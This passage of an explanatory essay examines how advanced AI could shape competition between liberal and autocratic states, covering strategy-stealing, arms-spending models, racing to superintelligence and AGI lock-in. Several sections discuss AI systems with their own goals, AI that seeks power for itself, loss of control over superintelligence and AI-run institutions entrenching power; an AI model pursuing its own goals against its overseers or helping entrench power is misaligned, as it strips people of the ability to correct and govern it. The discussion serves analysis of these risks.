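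Human oversight may slow a liberal state down. If a person had to approve each decision in a conflict, a rival that skipped this step could act first. But oversight also catches errors, and the delay would do little harm in most courts and pension offices, where speed matters less.

### Can an autocracy control its own AI?

Autocracies might lose their new advantages if AI escaped their control. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues from legal theory that even the strictest authoritarian governments cannot hold autonomous AI to account. Laws work by threatening people and companies with punishment, which doesn't deter a program. Veitch thinks democracies have the same problem, so the argument doesn't favor either side.

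Censors may find AI harder to control than earlier technology. CEPA's *Watch Out Russia and China* notes that search engines gave predictable results, which governments could easily block. A chatbot can phrase a forbidden idea in countless ways. China has responded by requiring major platforms to register their recommendation algorithms and by ordering human review of sensitive functions in generative AI. Chinese companies have still produced the strongest models that anyone can download, so political control has not yet severely held them back.

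An AI army could also threaten the ruler it was meant to protect. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI agents might have their own goals, which would conflict with those of leaders much as human supporters' goals do now. Even a perfectly obedient AI army would take orders from whoever held the passwords, so a dictator would have to trust a few engineers instead of thousands of officers. A small group is easier to watch, but it could seize power much faster.

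Liberal states face these dangers too. They may be better at noticing faults if engineers can report them without fear. Dividing control among several institutions would also make it harder for one malfunctioning system or one plotter to take over. But autocrats have strong reasons to keep AI under control, since their lives could depend on it. There is no evidence yet about which type of government would control advanced AI better.

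### Would a secure Chinese government relax its repression?

If China led the world in advanced AI, the Communist Party might no longer need to fear its own people. Some people expect this would make the Party more tolerant. A government that could stop any armed uprising with small drones would have less reason to punish jokes and private complaints. It could also afford to make everyone rich, and a party with communist roots might be more willing to share the output of automated factories than one that believed in free markets.

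Taiwan offers some support for this. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang, ended almost four decades of martial law in 1987 and later allowed free presidential elections. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that the party did so from a position of strength, because its leaders were confident they could keep winning. The party won the first direct presidential election, in 1996, but lost the next one. Taiwan's success as a democracy also suggests that Chinese culture is not what prevents freedom on the mainland.

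However, the Kuomintang needed educated workers and American protection, and a government that relied on machines would need both less. *Gradual Disempowerment* counts Taiwan and South Korea among the countries where investment in education and the rule of law helped lead to democracy two generations later. If this explanation is right, their history is a reason to expect people to have less freedom once the state no longer needs them.

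Governments also repress people for reasons other than staying in power. China's government has tried to assimilate Uyghurs and Tibetans, neither of whom could plausibly overthrow it. AI would make such a campaign cheaper, and a government secure in power could continue it at little risk. The Party's leaders might also still fear one another long after popular protest had stopped being a threat. Even if they allowed more criticism, people would have lost something important if criticism could never change who governed them.

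Supporters of an American lead add that open societies are better at discovering moral mistakes, because people can argue for unpopular causes such as animal welfare. They worry that a comfortable but unfree world would stop improving. Others reply that American leaders are more inclined to impose their values on everyone else, and that building AI in the United States does not guarantee it will serve liberal ends. That reply is more persuasive than it would have been ten years ago, because checks on the American president have recently weakened.

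The available evidence better supports those who doubt that the Party would relax. Dictatorships that gained better digital tools between 2000 and 2017 tended to use more torture and political killing. In Hong Kong, the government had ended the mass protests and jailed most leading opposition politicians by 2021, yet it passed another broad security law in 2024. Optimists can correctly answer that none of these governments felt completely safe, but their prediction then depends on a sense of security that no government has ever had.

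## Can a state with good values copy its rivals' strategies?

A government with humane values could, for the time being, behave exactly like a rival that lacks them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what would follow if copying a rival always worked. He was writing about people who have to compete with AI systems that don't share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", or power that they can use for whatever they like.

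The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, because an extra mark never hurts.

Suppose two states each hold half of the world's wealth, and one wants to build hospitals while the other wants statues of its ruler. If the assumption holds, both can build the same power stations, train the same AI systems and seek the same allies. They will act differently only when they spend what they have gained, and each will still have half. A state's values would then give it neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in competition, so it would need no slack to keep them. A state that started with 5% of the world's wealth would end up with about 5%, even if its values were good.

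Christiano uses this as a premise for other arguments and does not claim to have established it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who replied to the post, thinks it makes more sense as a goal, since people could work to make it true. Dai also separates the claim that people could win a fair share of influence from the claim that things would then turn out well. The second does not follow from the first, because a state could waste the influence it wins.

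### Spending later

A state that wants to spend money on its values can often wait. Suppose two states start with equal wealth, and whatever they reinvest grows by 5% a year. The ruthless state reinvests everything and has about 131 times its original wealth after a century. The humane state spends 1% of its wealth on its values every year, so its wealth grows by only about 4% a year. After a century it has about 50 times its original wealth and has spent about 12 times that original wealth on its values. If it had reinvested everything until then, it would have been as rich as its rival. It could then have spent the same amount on its values all at once and still had about 119 times its original wealth, instead of 50.

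Some writers apply this argument to the settlement of space. A spacecraft that builds copies of itself at each star would already carry enormous amounts of navigational and engineering data. An instruction to create happy societies once the expansion is over would add almost nothing to the load. If it slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, the craft would arrive about four days late after travelling ten billion light years at close to the speed of light.

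The argument depends on states eventually running out of new resources to claim. If they never did, there would never be a time to stop competing, and even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually decide who got nearly everything. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so even in space the resources that states can claim are finite. On Earth, land and sunlight run out much sooner.

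If a state copies its rivals by postponing spending on its values, people are harmed in the meantime, even if it can spend more later. A child who starves in the tenth year gains nothing from a surplus in the hundredth. Some values also require restraint, which a state can't postpone the way it can postpone spending. Treating later prisoners well wouldn't make up for a century of torturing earlier ones.

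Later governments also have to carry out the plan. If the state has a 1% chance each year of permanently abandoning its original values, it has about a 37% chance of still holding them after a century. Waiting another year is still worthwhile in this example, because it adds 5% to the money and reduces the chance that the state will spend it well by only 1%. If the risk were 10% a year, the state would do better to spend at once. Liberal states may face a higher risk than most, since their voters can elect a government with other plans.

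Most people also care less about the distant future than about next year. Christiano accepts that those who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it. He grants that this may give some AI systems an advantage, but thinks they would gain it only once. Dai answers that even one such loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Long Views Are Coming* that organisations might take longer views than people do if they were free to reinvest everything and competition rewarded those that grew. He is somewhat uneasy about creating powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of anyone alive. Competition may well reward patience, but a patient state could still be pursuing goals of little value.

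### What an agreement can fix

Human values could survive even if human workers can't compete with robots. Suppose robots run a country's shipyards, and voters choose to spend the profits on pensions for people who used to build ships. Human values still direct the robots' labour, and people benefit from it. A ruthless rival may have better robots, but replacing its workers does not in itself give it an advantage over a country that has done the same.

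A state might need to use resources, perhaps a tenth of its computing power, to check that its AI systems do what voters want. But a dictator also wants obedient AI systems and would have to do much of the same work. Even if obedience took no resources, a state could still be at a disadvantage because of what it asked its AI systems to do.

That disadvantage is different from negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. If two states each spend 10% of their output on missiles, and both cut this to 2%, the military balance stays about the same and each can spend another 8% of its output on other things. Both would prefer this, whatever they value, so the remedy is an agreement. But governments often don't trust one another enough to make one.

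An agreement helps much less when one side's values give it an advantage in the contest. Suppose a ruthless state can win a war by bombing cities and a humane one refuses to do so. They might still sign a treaty that bans such bombing, which would save many lives. But the ruthless state would expect something in return for giving up its advantage, perhaps a province or a share of trade, so the two sides would still not be equal. If a state's rulers valued having missiles as an end in itself, they would have no reason to sign a treaty that limited missiles.

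### Strategies that a humane state can't copy

Moral prohibitions are the simplest case, because a state can't copy a strategy it has forbidden itself to use. How much this disadvantages the state depends on how well the forbidden strategy works. A rule that protects prisoners can help an army by making enemy soldiers more willing to surrender. In the last weeks of the Second World War, many German soldiers fled west to surrender to American or British troops, who they expected would treat them better than the Soviet army would.

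A state with no absolute prohibitions may still defeat its own purpose by copying a rival. Suppose the fastest way to build power stations is to drive a million people from their land. A government that did this would inflict the kind of harm it was competing to prevent. The same would be true if the most productive AI workers were ones that suffered, and the government used them. The government might decide that the long-run benefits justify the harm, but rulers have often used that reasoning to excuse cruelties that did nothing to help their countries compete.

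The need to protect its citizens is another weakness for a state with good values. People need food and clean air, and an engineered virus could kill them. An automated state that didn't care about its inhabitants could lose them all and keep fighting. If both sides could release such a virus, only the state that cared about its people would risk losing what it was fighting for. Money removes this danger only if it can buy a reliable defence.

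Persuasion may also favour some values over others for reasons other than merit. A promise of revenge on a hated neighbour might win supporters faster than a defence of fair trials. A liberal state that lets its citizens read foreign propaganda faces a further problem if its rival blocks everything sent in the other direction, because a state can't copy that censorship and remain liberal.

Recklessness can win because, when several states gamble, at least one may succeed. Suppose three reckless states each rush out an untested weapons system that has an even chance of destroying the state that built it. There is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one state survives, and a survivor may then be ahead of a cautious state that spent those years on testing. If a failure destroyed every state, though, none would be ahead.

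Christiano worries that some people will hand their resources to an AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, without checking what it will do with them. Dai points out that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. For example, a parliament that approves only plans its members understand might reject a plan that a rival's AI is already carrying out.

### Does it pay not to care what your successors want?

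A state that doesn't care whether its values change can develop faster. Suppose each new generation of AI takes a year to build and is twice as productive as the last. If a humane state spends an extra month on each generation checking that it still serves its citizens, it will complete about 11 generations while its rival completes 12, and its AI will then be about half as productive as the rival's.

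Some writers on AI think there is at least a 30% chance that this kind of pressure will continue indefinitely. They start from the idea that a hard-working society will outgrow a pleasure-loving one. The usual reply is that pleasure-lovers can work hard now and enjoy themselves later. But they then have to make sure that their successors will still want to enjoy themselves, which a society content with any powerful successor doesn't have to do.

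The history of empires offers some support for this. Britain lost most of its American colonies in a revolution, but English language and law spread much further than they would have if Britain had founded only colonies it was sure to control. Complete indifference isn't the best strategy either, because a state whose successors have nothing in common with it hasn't really spread. Competition would probably favour states that cared somewhat, but not too much, about passing on their values.

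Computers might make values easier to preserve. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that error-correcting codes could almost eliminate accidental changes when software copies itself. But a mind can also change as it learns, gains new abilities or combines with others, and these changes are much harder to predict. He suspects that preventing them might require a society to ban experiments and never reorganise itself, which he considers undesirable in itself.

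If values do keep changing, it will be hard to preserve cruel ones too. A dictator who insists that every successor share an exact creed would have to do more checking than a liberal state that only wants its successors to be decent. People who take this possibility seriously expect neither human values nor a single fanatical goal to prevail permanently. Their rough guess is that the resulting future would be about a tenth as valuable as one that people controlled, but they think people today could still influence it. Inherited traits can survive long competition. Mammals, for example, have competed fiercely for their entire history and still have many features of much earlier animals.

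### Rivals that want only growth

A rival that wanted only to grow would be the hardest to copy. Suppose two states race to claim 100 uninhabited regions. If both preserve the resources they find, each gets 50. But a state can move faster by burning 90% of the resources in each region.

| What the two states do | Resources left to the humane state | Resources left to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both preserve | 50 | 50 |
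| Only the rival burns, and claims 60 regions | 40 | 6 |
| Both burn, and claim 50 regions each | 5 | 5 |

A rival that wanted to use the resources, even for a pointless purpose such as building statues, would not burn them, because it would end up with 6 regions' worth instead of 50. But a rival that cared only about territory would prefer 60 burnt regions to 50 intact ones, so no agreement to preserve the resources would appeal to it. The humane state shouldn't copy this rival's strategy of burning, since it would keep 5 regions' worth of resources instead of 40.

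Here the humane state loses a fifth of what it would otherwise have had, a serious but bearable loss. If burning let the rival claim 95 regions, the humane state would be left with 5 whatever it did. It might do better by burning the first few regions, while speed still affected who got the rest, and preserving later ones.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier of space behave. The settlers who reach each new star first will tend to be descendants of those who moved on quickly, whatever most people back home would have preferred. He uses this to predict how long colonists would stay at each stop, how many new ships they would launch and how fast those ships would fly.

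Selection needs many rounds to have this effect. The paper *Space races* notes that Hanson's settlers make short journeys, so there are many generations between the first colony and the last. Longer journeys mean fewer generations and less selection. If two kinds of settler start out equally common and one leaves 1% more descendants at each stop, it will be about 21,000 times as common as the other after a thousand stops, but only about 10% more common after ten.

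In a later essay, Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants might wastefully strip each place bare or disturb it as little as possible, depending largely on how strongly they coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they mostly compete, whereas governments can at least make rules together.

No government today wants only growth. Judging a state's prospects against the most dangerous rival imaginable would be misleading, because one can invent an opponent that would beat almost any set of values. A milder and more realistic problem is that leaders who pursue growth or military power as a means to something else may come to want it for its own sake. If this makes their states stronger, other states may come to resemble them.

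### Do these failures always favour bad values?

Cruel and dogmatic states also rule out useful strategies. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics because it conflicted with official doctrine, and its plant breeders lost access to methods that American breeders were using. A state that despises foreigners can't easily copy a rival that recruits the best foreign scientists. Cruel states also have trouble persuading the people their values would harm, so states with good values may have the advantage in persuasion.

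Persecution also uses up resources. During the Second World War, the Nazi regime diverted trains, guards and skilled workers to the murder of Europe's Jews while its armies were short of all three. If it had used them for the war instead, it could have won more battles, or at least lost them more slowly.

But a cruel government can also postpone acting on its values. Hitler told associates that he would settle accounts with the churches after the war, because he didn't want to divide Germans while they were fighting. The strategy-stealing assumption would therefore protect cruel ideologies as much as humane ones. A regime that behaved sensibly for a century and then began its persecutions could be far more dangerous than one that weakened itself by starting at once.

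Where copying fails, the states that gain most may be indifferent to people, rather than humane or especially cruel. A government gives up some strength when it persecutes a productive minority or shelters refugees it can't employ, and an indifferent government would do neither. It might treat people well while they were useful and then stop feeding them.

### Can competition create good values?

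Some AI researchers are more hopeful about competition, because it produced human values. Our ancestors lived under severe natural selection and still became capable of friendship, curiosity and play. Groups whose members helped one another could defeat people who fought alone. Anger at cheats helped keep such groups together by motivating people to punish anyone who took more than a fair share. On this view, many human values are rules of thumb for living with others who are about as strong as we are, and AI systems that faced similar problems might arrive at similar rules.

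Competition doesn't necessarily make everyone the same, either. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet there are thousands of species. When one becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses, which stops it from taking over. States do something similar when they ally against the strongest power.

Even selfish states could come to cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose two states trade every year, and honest trade earns each of them 3. A state that cheats earns 5 that year, but its partner never trusts it again, so it earns only 1 in each later year. Cheating therefore gains it 2 once but loses it 2 in every later year, and it does better by trading honestly if the relationship has a better than even chance of continuing each year. AI might strengthen this incentive by helping states remember every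 broken promise and perhaps inspect one another's software.

The example applies only to states that need each other. A state with overwhelming power can take what it wants and doesn't need a partner's trust. Even states that treat their equals well may not extend that treatment to anyone weaker. People have cooperated with one another on an enormous scale while treating farm animals very badly, and machines might treat people the same way.

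Critics also object that a capable planner can cooperate without caring about anyone. Unlike a person who loves a friend, it would stop helping once it had nothing to gain. Habits of cooperation would not keep it helping for long, since even ordinary people quickly drop habits that stop being useful. Companies keep contracts and protect their reputations, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit.

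The hopeful researchers concede part of this, saying that competition can produce goodness and sometimes has, but not reliably. They add that slack is no more reliable, because values that face no pressure may drift into something strange. But slack at least lets people who already have good values act on them, while competition preserves those values only while they are useful.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that humour, music and dancing may stop being useful. They may have evolved partly because they are hard to fake, and so show others that a person is healthy or clever. Advanced minds could show their qualities by hiring an auditor to inspect them directly. Banks already rely more on an applicant's account statements than on an expensive watch when they decide whether to lend.

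### Bostrom's two bad futures

In one of the futures Bostrom describes, people have become software. To save money, they buy more and more of their thinking from specialised programs, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors grow faster. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In another future, the workers are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because any time spent on love or games would put them behind.

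Bostrom argues that past progress is weak evidence that competition will keep producing good results, but he does not predict either outcome. He also points out that humane societies could lose without disappearing. They might keep their territory and population forever while their share of the world's resources shrank towards zero. He would still regard this as a disaster, because the humane societies would have used the rest of those resources for more worthwhile purposes.

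Bostrom argues that a single state can't solve the problem. It could tax mindless programs and subsidise conscious ones at home, but if this made it less productive, selection would resume between states. Its leaders might foresee being overtaken and drop the policy before it happened. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful AI or a permanent alliance.

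Bostrom allows that humane states might also survive a struggle by joining the winning side. The sides in a war rarely divide into humane and cruel, as Britain and America's alliance with Stalin shows. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, its humane members might remain safe after it won. But he considers this a damaging and dangerous way to reach what would in effect be a singleton.

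His argument against a single humane state assumes that protecting its values would keep slowing its growth. If protecting them reduces its resources but not its growth rate, or can wait until the expansion is over, its share need not shrink towards nothing. It would still have to defend that share against stronger neighbours, and whether it could do so without a singleton depends on how many resources conquest takes.

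## What would make competition between AI-empowered states tight or loose?

A humane state can keep its share of the world's resources only if it can defend them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. A state can use its weapons to deter the other, take its territory, or win concessions without going to war. Both states would be better off if both armed less, but they can cut their forces only so far before one of them would gain more by attacking than by keeping the peace. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

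Some invented numbers show how such a limit works. Suppose two states each produce 100 a year and spend A of it on arms, which leaves 100 − A for everything else. Either can launch a surprise attack by putting its whole output into the war for a year. A victor then gets 120 a year, its own 100 plus 20 that it takes from the loser, and no longer needs an army. A loser gets nothing. Attacking is harder than defending, so each unit the attacker spends counts for only a fifth as much as a unit of defence, and the attacker wins with probability 20/(20 + A). If both states care mainly about the long run, neither attacks as long as

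100 − A ≥ 120 × 20/(20 + A)

If neither state has any arms, an attack always succeeds and raises the attacker's income from 100 to 120. Each state must spend at least about 5.4 on arms (A) to remove the temptation to attack. Rivalry therefore forces each state to spend a little over 5% of its output on arms, and it can use the rest as it likes.

If attacking becomes twice as effective, the necessary spending nearly quadruples, to 20%. If it becomes two and a half times as effective, no amount of arms keeps the peace. Fearon attributes this to a feedback loop. A state that arms to deter its neighbour has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so it has more to gain from a victory that would let it disarm. Its neighbour then has to arm more heavily to deter it.

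The value of what a conqueror can take matters just as much. In the original example, if the victor could take 60 from the loser instead of 20, each state would again have to spend 20% of its output on arms. Advanced AI might raise the value of conquest in this way, because captured factories run by robots would have no workers to go on strike or join a resistance movement. Conquerors have profited from rich economies before. In the Second World War, Germany extracted more food from industrialised France than from agrarian Ukraine (Harrison 2004, *Why the Rich Won*). A defender could make conquest less attractive by preparing to erase its AI systems and wreck its chip plants before an invader reached them.

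A conqueror's gains also depend on its values. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013), Fearon assumes that democracies will not exploit the people of territories they conquer. In his model, two democracies therefore need few arms against each other, while autocracies arm against each other and sometimes fight. When a democracy faces an autocracy of about the same size, the democracy tends to arm more, presumably because only the autocracy would profit from conquest. A state's commitment not to exploit conquered people can thus put it at a disadvantage by making its rival safer. Fearon's assumption is strong, since Britain and France kept exploiting colonies after becoming democracies.

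### What states have actually spent

Military budgets give a rough idea of how much rivalry has required in practice. The 1943 shares of national income come from Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998), a review of Mark Harrison's book on the Second World War. The world figure for 1960 comes from Our World in Data, and the 2025 figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

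| Year | State | Military spending as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Germany and the Soviet Union | about two-thirds |
| 1943 | Britain | more than half |
| 1943 | United States and Japan | close to half |
| 1960 | World | 6% |
| 2025 | World | 2.5% |
| 2025 | United States | 3.1% |
| 2025 | China | 1.7% |
| 2025 | Russia | 7.5% |
| 2025 | Ukraine | 40% |

During the Cold War, the superpowers spent a larger share of their output on defence than the world average. The United States spent about 9% in 1960, and most Western estimates for the Soviet Union were above 10%.

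The share of income that the two strongest states now spend on their armed forces is a small fraction of what great powers spent in 1943, so they have plenty of room for other things. Britain spent about as large a share of its income on its campaign against the slave trade as China now spends on its armed forces.

A low military budget does not always mean that a state is safe. Germany spent only 1.1% of its output on defence in 2016, partly because it could rely on American protection. It spent 2.3% in 2025 and has promised 3.5% by 2029. Slack can also disappear quickly. Ukraine's defence spending rose from 3.7% of output in 2016 to 40% in 2025, excluding the military aid it received, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donors. A country could not spend half its output on war indefinitely, since it would have to neglect its houses, railways and schools. Military budgets also don't show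 whether a state is slowly falling behind in growth.

Harrison's study of both world wars suggests that rich states could get by without being prepared for war. They tended to spend a smaller share of their income on defence in peacetime than poorer states did, yet they fielded more soldiers and weapons in wartime. He finds that plans and preparations had little identifiable influence compared with a country's size and wealth. But the rich states needed time, because economic strength began to matter only after Germany's attacks had stalled, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. France was defeated in 1940 before its economic strength could matter. If AI-directed forces could win a war in a week, a peaceful state would have to keep its army ready in advance, and rich countries would lose much of the slack they have had.

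Automation would also change how much of a state's output can go to war. *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) describes how Russian factories switched to weapons during the First World War and had little to sell to the peasants, so the peasants kept their grain, the towns went hungry and the government fell. A state whose workers were machines would not have this problem and could put nearly everything into fighting. A humane state would still have to feed its people, but if that took 5% of its output, a ruthless rival of the same size could put only about 5% more into fighting. By comparison, the main Allied powers had about twice the output of the main Axis powers in 1942.

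### Would AI help attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to conquer a state with those needed to resist conquest. When conquest takes relatively few resources, states usually have less slack, as in the example. But Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* and argues that, under some conditions, a greater advantage for attackers leads to better outcomes. Nuclear weapons suggest one way this could happen. Nobody can reliably stop a large missile attack, so a state that can hide a few dozen missiles can deter a much bigger enemy without matching its army.

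AI could take this protection away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. It might also help attackers invent biological weapons. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. For instance, a submarine fleet can use decoys, and the defending state would have AI too. Rendall and colleagues add that an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

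How tight competition is may also depend on how much both sides invest. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that extra investment often favours attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose both sides use AI to search a program for security flaws. A little searching helps the attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. With enough searching, the defenders find and repair nearly all the flaws. If other kinds of conflict follow the same pattern, the most dangerous period would come early, while armies were still adopting AI, and slack would increase afterwards.

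### How many contenders, and how far ahead is the leader?

Each additional contender makes it more likely that at least one will be ruthless. If each has an independent one in ten chance of getting a ruthless government, the chance of at least one such government is 19% with two contenders and 65% with ten. More governments also have to sign any agreement, and a single refusal can ruin it. But a threatened state with more neighbours has more possible allies.

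Competition can be tight even with only two contenders. In 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were the main rivals, the world spent more than twice as large a share of its output on arms as it does now. AI could reduce the number of serious contenders because the most advanced systems are expensive to develop. Copying those systems could increase the number, and so could the long supply chain for advanced chips, which gives smaller countries some power over larger ones.

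A leader's slack depends mostly on how far ahead it is. A state that leads by a year can spend three months testing a new system and still be nine months ahead. If it led by two months, the same tests would put it behind. But a large lead takes slack away from other states, which may have to accept the leader's terms.

Analysts disagree about whether AI will make leads larger. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design ever better AI systems, and a small head start might become overwhelming. Others think that spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. Governments may also find it hard to tell who is ahead, so a leader might have slack without knowing it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

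A lead can be dangerous for the leader too, because states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over work in its data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. An intelligence explosion that was clearly under way might frighten a government as much as those missiles did, and a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could give it an occasion to attack.

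### How long could growth keep speeding up?

Suppose two otherwise identical economies double every two years, and one is a year ahead of the other. If that rate holds, the leader stays about 1.4 times as large as the follower. But suppose AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. The leader is then nearly 8 times as large as the follower when it completes its tenth doubling, and about 65 times as large when it completes its fifteenth.

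If growth stops after ten doublings because land, energy or useful new ideas run out, the follower will reach the leader's size one year later. The follower's values then survive unless the leader uses that year to disarm it or to claim resources others cannot replace. A long period of accelerating growth is therefore the most dangerous case for every state except the leader.

Once growth has stopped everywhere, a state can no longer fall further behind because its ideology slows its growth. It can then keep an ideology that weakens it, as long as the advantage this gives its neighbours is too small for them to conquer it.

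How much AI could speed up growth is uncertain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, manufacturing and training before they make a country stronger. If so, a leading country's advantage in strength would grow more slowly than its lead in technology, and rivals would have longer to respond.

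### Can states check that others are keeping an agreement?

Rival states rarely agree to limit their forces, even though both would gain from it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to know whether a state is cheating, but what they see may also help its rival plan an attack.

AI makes some inspection harder. A satellite can detect a large data centre by its size and power supply, but not a better algorithm running inside it, so a treaty that limited chips might lose its effect as software improved. AI might also make inspection easier. An AI inspector could report only whether a state had broken the rules and then erase everything else it had seen, although both sides would first have to agree that nobody had tampered with it. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced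 AI might let countries make binding commitments. That would increase slack more than almost anything else, because states would no longer have to arm themselves in case others broke their promises.

### How competition could end

One state could outgrow all the others. If its economy became 65 times as large as its nearest rival's, it could match that rival's entire output with less than 2% of its own.

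Competition could also end when somebody builds AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project would control its AI, which might be able to raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competitor. A private company is the least likely to get that far, since its government could take it over. A government project would be harder to stop, but other countries could still threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips.

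The note favours a coalition of democracies over a single country, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It also prefers a coalition to a world government. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The coalition would have a time limit, after which its members would renegotiate it. Members would hold fixed shares of the vote so that nobody could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

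China and Russia would see such a coalition as their rivals taking control of the world. Forethought accepts that countries left out might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. It recommends giving them large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. It's unclear what would make such a guarantee credible once the coalition was strong enough to break it.

Whoever won could then try to make its values permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to lock in particular values or institutions, keeping them in power for a very long time. Human institutions change partly because their members die or want something else. An institution run by AI could store its values in many places and consult a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard question arose. It could also have several copies vote. If three copies each had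 an independent 1% chance of drifting from the original values, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about 0.03%.

A dominant institution would also have to prevent outsiders from overthrowing it. Its AI systems would far outnumber everyone else, so it could easily watch for people building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. The report concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, but leaves open whether anyone would want that.

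The argument assumes that people first learn to give AI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Voting also fails if every copy drifts in the same direction, perhaps because they all come to accept the same philosophical argument. The report answers that a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid that kind of philosophy. This would work equally well to preserve a constitution that protects free speech or a creed that punishes heresy, although the ban would violate the constitution.

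The end of competition gives the winner slack whatever its values are, because no rivals are left to take advantage of its choices. If nobody can conquer a state, outgrow it or tempt others to imitate its enemies, its policies can be as wasteful as it likes. Suppose it has to spend 3% of its output on preventing challenges. It could spend the other 97% on curing disease, or on monuments and prisons, without threatening its hold on power. A winner that wanted only growth would have the same slack but wouldn't use it. People who worry that competition will destroy humane values therefore have a reason to want it to end. But its end would also remove any penalty that competition might eventually have imposed on cruelty, so whether people want or fear that end, they should care a great deal about who would win.

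### Does racing make sense?

Some American leaders believe that their country has no slack in AI. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that this reasoning defeats itself. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers. The winner might also lose control of the system, or use it to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other.

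To see what this depends on, suppose two evenly matched states are developing superintelligence. The state that builds it first has a 5% chance of losing control of it if it was careful, and a 40% chance if it raced. If only one state races, it has a 70% chance of being first. The table shows a state's chance of being first and staying in control.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
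| State is careful | 47.5% | 28.5% |
| State races | 42% | 30% |

A state does worse by racing if its rival is careful, but slightly better by racing if its rival races too. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if the state thinks there is more than about a one in five chance that its rival will also be careful.

If a racing state has only a 10% chance of losing control, racing against a careful rival succeeds 63% of the time. Each state then wants to race whatever the other does, and only an enforceable agreement can stop them. Much of the dispute about racing is therefore about how dangerous hurried development would be. It is also about how bad a rival's victory would be, because a government that could tolerate that outcome has less reason to risk racing.

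Rendall and colleagues think the danger is serious, citing a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043. They also argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could start the race it fears. They advise the United States to improve safety both on its own and with China. But China's intentions are hard to observe, and they can change faster than a rival can regain a lost lead.

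*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence instead. It predicts that states will sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing, and careful states would have more slack. But Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks could stop a large programme, and strikes on a nuclear power's territory could be worse than the race they were meant to prevent.

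MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that fast change with few rules tends to favor the least scrupulous, because those who stop to ask whether they should do something fall behind those who don't. Even a race between two democracies could therefore put power in the hands of their most reckless officials or companies.

### What happened when companies tried to slow down

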